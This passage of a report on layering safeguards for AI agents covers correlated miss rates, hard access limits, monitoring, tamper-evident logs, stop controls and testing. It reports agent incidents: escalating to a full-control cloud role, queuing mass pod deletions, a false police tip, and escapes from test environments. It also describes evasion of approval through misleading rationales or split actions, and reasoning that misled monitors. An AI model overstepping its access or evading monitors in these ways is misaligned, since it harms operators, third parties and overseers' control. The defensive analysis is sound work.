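Designers usually combine several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Dehghantanha considers it mandatory for agents because "no single safeguard is reliable under worst-case inputs". An extra layer helps only if it catches what the others miss.

### When miss rates multiply

The combined miss rate of two checks is the product of their individual miss rates only if the checks are independent, as with two human approvers. If they tend to fail on the same actions, the combined rate is the first check's miss rate times the second check's miss rate on the actions the first missed, which may be much higher than the second check's overall rate.

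Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers lets us compare these two rates, because the company also ran its automated reviewer on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The counts published by Anthropic give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

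The testers approved 86.4 percent of all the commands and 110 of the 116 that the reviewer missed, so adding a person to the reviewer raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have approved about 100 of the 116.

The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, though Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few repeated commands could distort the comparison. The gap probably exists because commands that a model classifies as harmless often look harmless to people too.

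This overlap explains only a small part of the disappointing result. Even with full independence, detection would have reached only 90.5 percent, because the testers refused so few commands of any kind. A careful person who independently missed 10 percent would have raised detection to 98.9 percent.

### Shared causes of failure

A cause that defeats every check at once sets a minimum miss rate that more checks can't lower. Suppose this happens for a share c of dangerous actions, and each of n checks independently misses a share m of the rest. The combined miss rate is:

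c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

If c is 1 percent and m is about 9 percent, each check misses 10 percent overall, and adding checks has this effect:

| Number of checks | Miss rate if fully independent | Miss rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

With five checks, a designer who simply multiplied the rates would underestimate the danger by a factor of 1,000.

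The accidents had shared causes of this kind. At DataTalks.Club, both the agent and Grigorev relied on the same wrong list of resources. At PocketOS, a single deletion request removed the data and the backups that the company could see. *Agents of Chaos*, a review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) of attacks on agents, describes two weaknesses that human and automated approval share. An agent can get past both by giving a misleading rationale or by splitting a dangerous action into several harmless-looking steps.

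After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested several monitors separately to see which would have caught them. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion. These results probably overstate how well the new monitors work, since Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

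A designer can look for shared causes of failure by asking, for each pair of safeguards, what single problem would defeat both. Common causes are a false document that both rely on, a credential that controls both, or an administrator who can switch both off. Using a different model as the reviewer helps little if it reads the same false document.

### Why a hard limit is different

Suppose the 110 commands that got past both the reviewer and the testers all tried to delete a database. The company would lose $550 million if each command reached a separate $5 million live database, but only $55,000 if each reached a $500 test copy, even though the reviewer and the testers missed the same commands in both cases. To get the same 10,000-fold reduction from checks alone, the company would need four more independent checks, each with a 10 percent miss rate.

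Access limits tend to fail for different reasons than reviewers do, usually because somebody configured them wrongly, so the two seldom fail together. But a misconfigured limit lets through every dangerous action until somebody notices, whereas a reviewer lets through only some. Anthropic found this out when the configuration of the test environment was almost its only barrier.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

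- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of containers, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
- An agent with instructions to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

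The reviewer worked each time, but it misses about one dangerous command in nine, so it shouldn't be the only protection against losses of this size. A hard limit could cover each case: egress control for the report, a cap on deletions for the pods, and a rule that an agent can't grant more access than it has.

### Limits on speed and spending

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It sets a ceiling on the damage before someone intervenes:

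maximum damage = actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops × damage per action

If a rate limit lets an agent stop at most 20 pods a minute and the team needs ten minutes to halt it, the company loses up to 200 pods instead of 2,000. A rate limit does not prevent a single disastrous request like the one at PocketOS. It also works badly if the agent can put a thousand deletions into one call, so the limit has to count affected items as well as calls.

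An agent's spending needs its own cap. Dehghantanha lists "Denial of Cash" among the goals of attackers, who may trap an agent in a loop or make it rent expensive servers. A mistake can be just as expensive. The cap has to block new spending rather than just send an alert, because an email sent at 2 am may go unread until morning. The agent should also have a separate cloud account, since reaching the cap on a shared one could take the company's website offline.

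### A false tip that police learned of after 81 days

Monitoring means checking an agent's actions, live or from records, and raising an alert when something seems wrong. In a case from October 2026, the alert came late.

In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the page's form to say it might have information about a murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

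The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. That was fortunate, because the safeguard that worked belonged to the police, and Anthropic had no control over it. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on it or contacted a grieving family before anyone told them it was false. A correction on the first day would have prevented most of that.

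Anthropic may have spent some of the 81 days investigating the case after finding it. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company discovered the problems in a review that began in July. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов, the restriction will last until the company is confident that it can monitor its agents. A narrower limit, such as a browser that can open pages but can't submit forms, might also have prevented the tip.

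### Monitoring that leads to action

Searching old records is slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, so Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

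For its own tests, Anthropic now uses a live monitor that checks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

An alert is no use if the person who receives it dismisses it. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training exercises, staff sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which kept the flawed exercises in use longer. A company should record who dismissed each alert and why, and have someone else recheck a sample.

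### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

After an accident, investigators need to know what the agent read, what it did and which permissions it had. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of cause: the way developers built the agent, the situation it worked in, and the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. If an agent leaks data after a prompt injection, the causes might include poor filtering by the developer as well as the malicious web page, and each suggests a different fix.

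Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to distinguish such causes. Public incident databases rarely include the agent's reasoning, which is often too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues want developers and companies that deploy agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

Ordinary software outside the agent's sandbox should write the log and send each entry to an account where the agent can't change or delete anything. The software can also link the entries with a one-way function H, like the one in macaroons:

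hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

Changing an old entry changes every later value of h. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest value somewhere else. The log omits anything that bypasses the software that writes it. It may contain customers' data and passwords, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

### A stop control outside the agent

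A stop control ends an agent's work on command, and it must work without the agent's cooperation. It should revoke the agent's credentials, cancel its queued work and stop its helper agents, because helpers, scheduled jobs and queued requests may continue after someone closes the agent's window. In Anthropic's pod incident, for example, the agent had already queued deletions.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has converted only half of a table to a new format. The company should use transactions where it can and have written instructions for operations where it can't. The agent also needs a way to stop itself and report a problem, which one model in the cybersecurity incidents didn't have.

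### One complete design

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to release new versions of its website and maintain its customer database. The shop can start by listing the agent's possible actions and rating how much harm each could do, using Anthropic's severity scale as a reference. The scale rates overwriting a scratch file 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Whether an action can be reversed then helps determine which safeguards it needs.

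| Tier | Example actions | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Run tests, edit draft code, change a test database with invented customers | 0–2 | Yes | Sandbox with no route to live systems |
| Reviewed | Release a new version to 5 percent of visitors, correct one customer's address | 3–6 | Yes, from the saved version or value | Automated reviewer, rate limit, automatic rollback |
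| Approved | Delete one customer's record, retire an old table | 7–8 | For seven days | Automated reviewer, approval by the database's owner, delayed deletion |
| Withheld | Delete the database or its backups, export customer data, change permissions or logs | 9–10 | No, or only with great difficulty | No credential that allows it |

When the shop needs an action that is withheld from the agent, a person carries it out from an account the agent can't use. The agent has its own identity, and an intermediary holds its credentials for each tier. Live monitoring, logs, spending caps and a stop control apply to every tier. The shop keeps backups with another provider.

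Letting the agent release software creates a gap that readers could miss in this table. The website has its own database account, and any code the agent releases runs with that account's permissions. An agent that can't delete a database table directly could release a web page that deletes it. The shop therefore has to stop the website's account from deleting database tables too, and check code changes before release. Anthropic uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code, according to its August post.

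The gradual release limits the damage from a bad version. Software compares error rates for the 5 percent of visitors on the new version with those for everyone else, and restores the old version if errors rise. Restoring it works only while the old version can still use the database, so the agent shouldn't remove any table in the same step as the release.

### Tracing a mistaken deletion

An engineer asks the agent to remove the customer table left over from a move to a new system. The project's notes list this table as `customers_v1`, but nobody finished the move, and the website still uses `customers_v1` at checkout.

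1. **Model.** The agent believes the notes and writes a command to delete the table.
2. **Permissions.** The database refuses, because the agent's account can't delete tables. The agent switches to the permitted tool, which retires a table after approval.
3. **Automated reviewer.** The engineer asked for the old table's removal, and the tool call appears to do just that. The reviewer allows it.
4. **Approval.** Ordinary software checks the table and sends a request to the database owner's phone: "Retire customers_v1. 84,000 customers. Last used 3 seconds ago." She is in a meeting and approves it without reading the last line.
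5. **Delayed deletion.** The tool renames the table, so the website can't find it, and schedules the actual deletion for seven days later. Checkout stops working.
6. **Monitoring and stop control.** Two minutes later, the error rate crosses a threshold. Monitoring software revokes the agent's credentials and calls the engineer on duty.
7. **Undo.** She finds the tool call in the log and restores the table's name. Checkout works again after 12 minutes. At 100 orders an hour, the shop has lost about 20.
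8. **Backup.** If the tool had erased the table immediately, she would have needed the outside backup. A restore lasting four and a half hours would have cost about 450 orders, plus any changes made since the last copy.

The model and the reviewer both failed because neither had information that the table was still in use. The approval request included that information, but the owner overlooked it.

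An easy improvement would be for software to refuse to retire any table that the website has used in the past 30 days. That would stop this mistake at step 4, no matter how busy the owner is.

None of this would help if the agent had emailed the table to an outsider. To prevent that, the shop relies on denying the agent permission to export data and on egress control, and it should test those two limits most often.

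### Testing each layer as if the others had failed

In normal operation, the earlier layers block most of the worst cases, so the later ones rarely have to handle them. An organization might go for years without learning that its delayed deletion is broken. To find out, it has to test each layer separately, using a copy of its systems wherever a failed test could do damage.

| Layer | What testers assume has gone wrong | Test |
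|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The model wants to delete everything, and every check allows it | Use the agent's credentials to try to delete a table, a backup and a log entry |
| Automated reviewer | The model proposes a dangerous action | Replay dangerous actions from the shop's own logs |
| Approval | The reviewer has allowed the action | Plant a fake dangerous request |
| Monitoring and stop control | A person has approved a mass deletion | Start one on the copy and time how long it takes to stop, including queued work |
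| Delayed deletion | Nobody has noticed for six days | Restore the data on the sixth day |
| Backup | The agent has destroyed the live account | Restore with only the credentials and instructions kept outside it |

The shop should also run the same set of dangerous actions through every check, including actions an earlier check would have blocked, and count how many get past all the checks. Ordinary logs can't provide this number, because a person never sees the actions the reviewer stopped. Anthropic could measure the overlap between its reviewer and its testers only because both had judged every command.

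As with sandbox escapes, rare combined failures take a lot of testing to find. Confirming a combined miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test cases without a miss. Few companies will manage that, which is another reason to limit access.

### Official guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) led joint guidance on agentic AI with partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, expand an agent's role gradually and avoid giving it broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend continuous monitoring and human oversight.

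The shop's design reflects the same priorities but is riskier, because the agent can change live customer records. To follow the guidance closely, the shop could start with the free tier and add reviewed actions only after the logs and tests justify them. It might decide never to let the agent retire tables, since a person can do that in a few minutes a month.

In a February 2026 concept paper, the cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considered the narrower problem of how companies could use existing identity standards to identify agents, authorise them and connect their actions to the people they act for. Identity controls that limited the token to managing domains would have blocked the PocketOS deletion. But identity controls would not have stopped the shop's mistaken deletion, because the right agent used the right credential on behalf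 of an authorised engineer.

### Where published safeguards concentrate

Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 separate safeguards in 98 sources on attacks against agents.

| Type | Purpose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep malicious content or tools out | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Identify suspicious content or behaviour | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limit the effects of a successful attack | 48 | 10.6% |
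| Corrective | Repair what the attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Support the response afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

More than 85 percent of these safeguards try to prevent or detect attacks, and only about 14 percent deal with what happens if one succeeds. This may be partly because a new filter for one kind of attack can be enough for a paper, while sandboxing is an old idea that limits many kinds at once. The count therefore understates what containment contributes.

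Truong-Le and colleagues classify human approval as containment, although it comes before any harm occurs. Their two coders initially agreed on a safeguard's type only 69 percent of the time. Their review also excludes ordinary model errors, so it doesn't measure how much work goes into preventing accidents like those at PocketOS and SaaStr.

Truong-Le and colleagues found that the sources linked a safeguard to a particular attack 660 times, but 57.9 percent of those links had no direct test behind them. They rated protection as strong in 32 of the 278 tested links, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A company that picks five published defences may therefore know little about how well each works, and even less about how they work together.

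### What the layers cost

The shop's design delays most actions very little. Free actions run immediately, and the reviewer takes seconds. Actions that need approval can wait hours for the right person, which is tolerable if there are only a few a week. A well-placed safeguard can also save time by replacing a more annoying one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's business users submit about 25 percent more code changes with auto mode, although people who choose it may already have been more productive.

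Upkeep is the larger expense. From April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Even so, it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents began. The shop has far fewer systems to protect, but someone still has to update its permissions, replace expired credentials and retest each layer after every major change.

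Without that work, layers fail silently. Suppose each of eight safeguards has a 2 percent chance of breaking in any month, perhaps because an employee changes a setting. The chance that at least one breaks that month is about 15 percent. If nobody tests them for a year, each has about a 22 percent chance of having broken. The shop may not notice, because the remaining layers still stop most mistakes.

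Many layers can also make people careless. The database's owner may approve a request because a reviewer has already allowed it, and the reviewer's designers may accept a higher miss rate because a person will check. Managers may then give the agent more access because the list of safeguards looks long. To counter this, the shop can decide how much access to give based on the damage that would follow if every check failed.

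A small company that can't maintain eight layers should keep those that need the least daily attention. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, these are a credential limited to the task, a delay before any deletion becomes final, and a tested backup with another provider. An automated reviewer is a useful addition, but it can't replace any of these.
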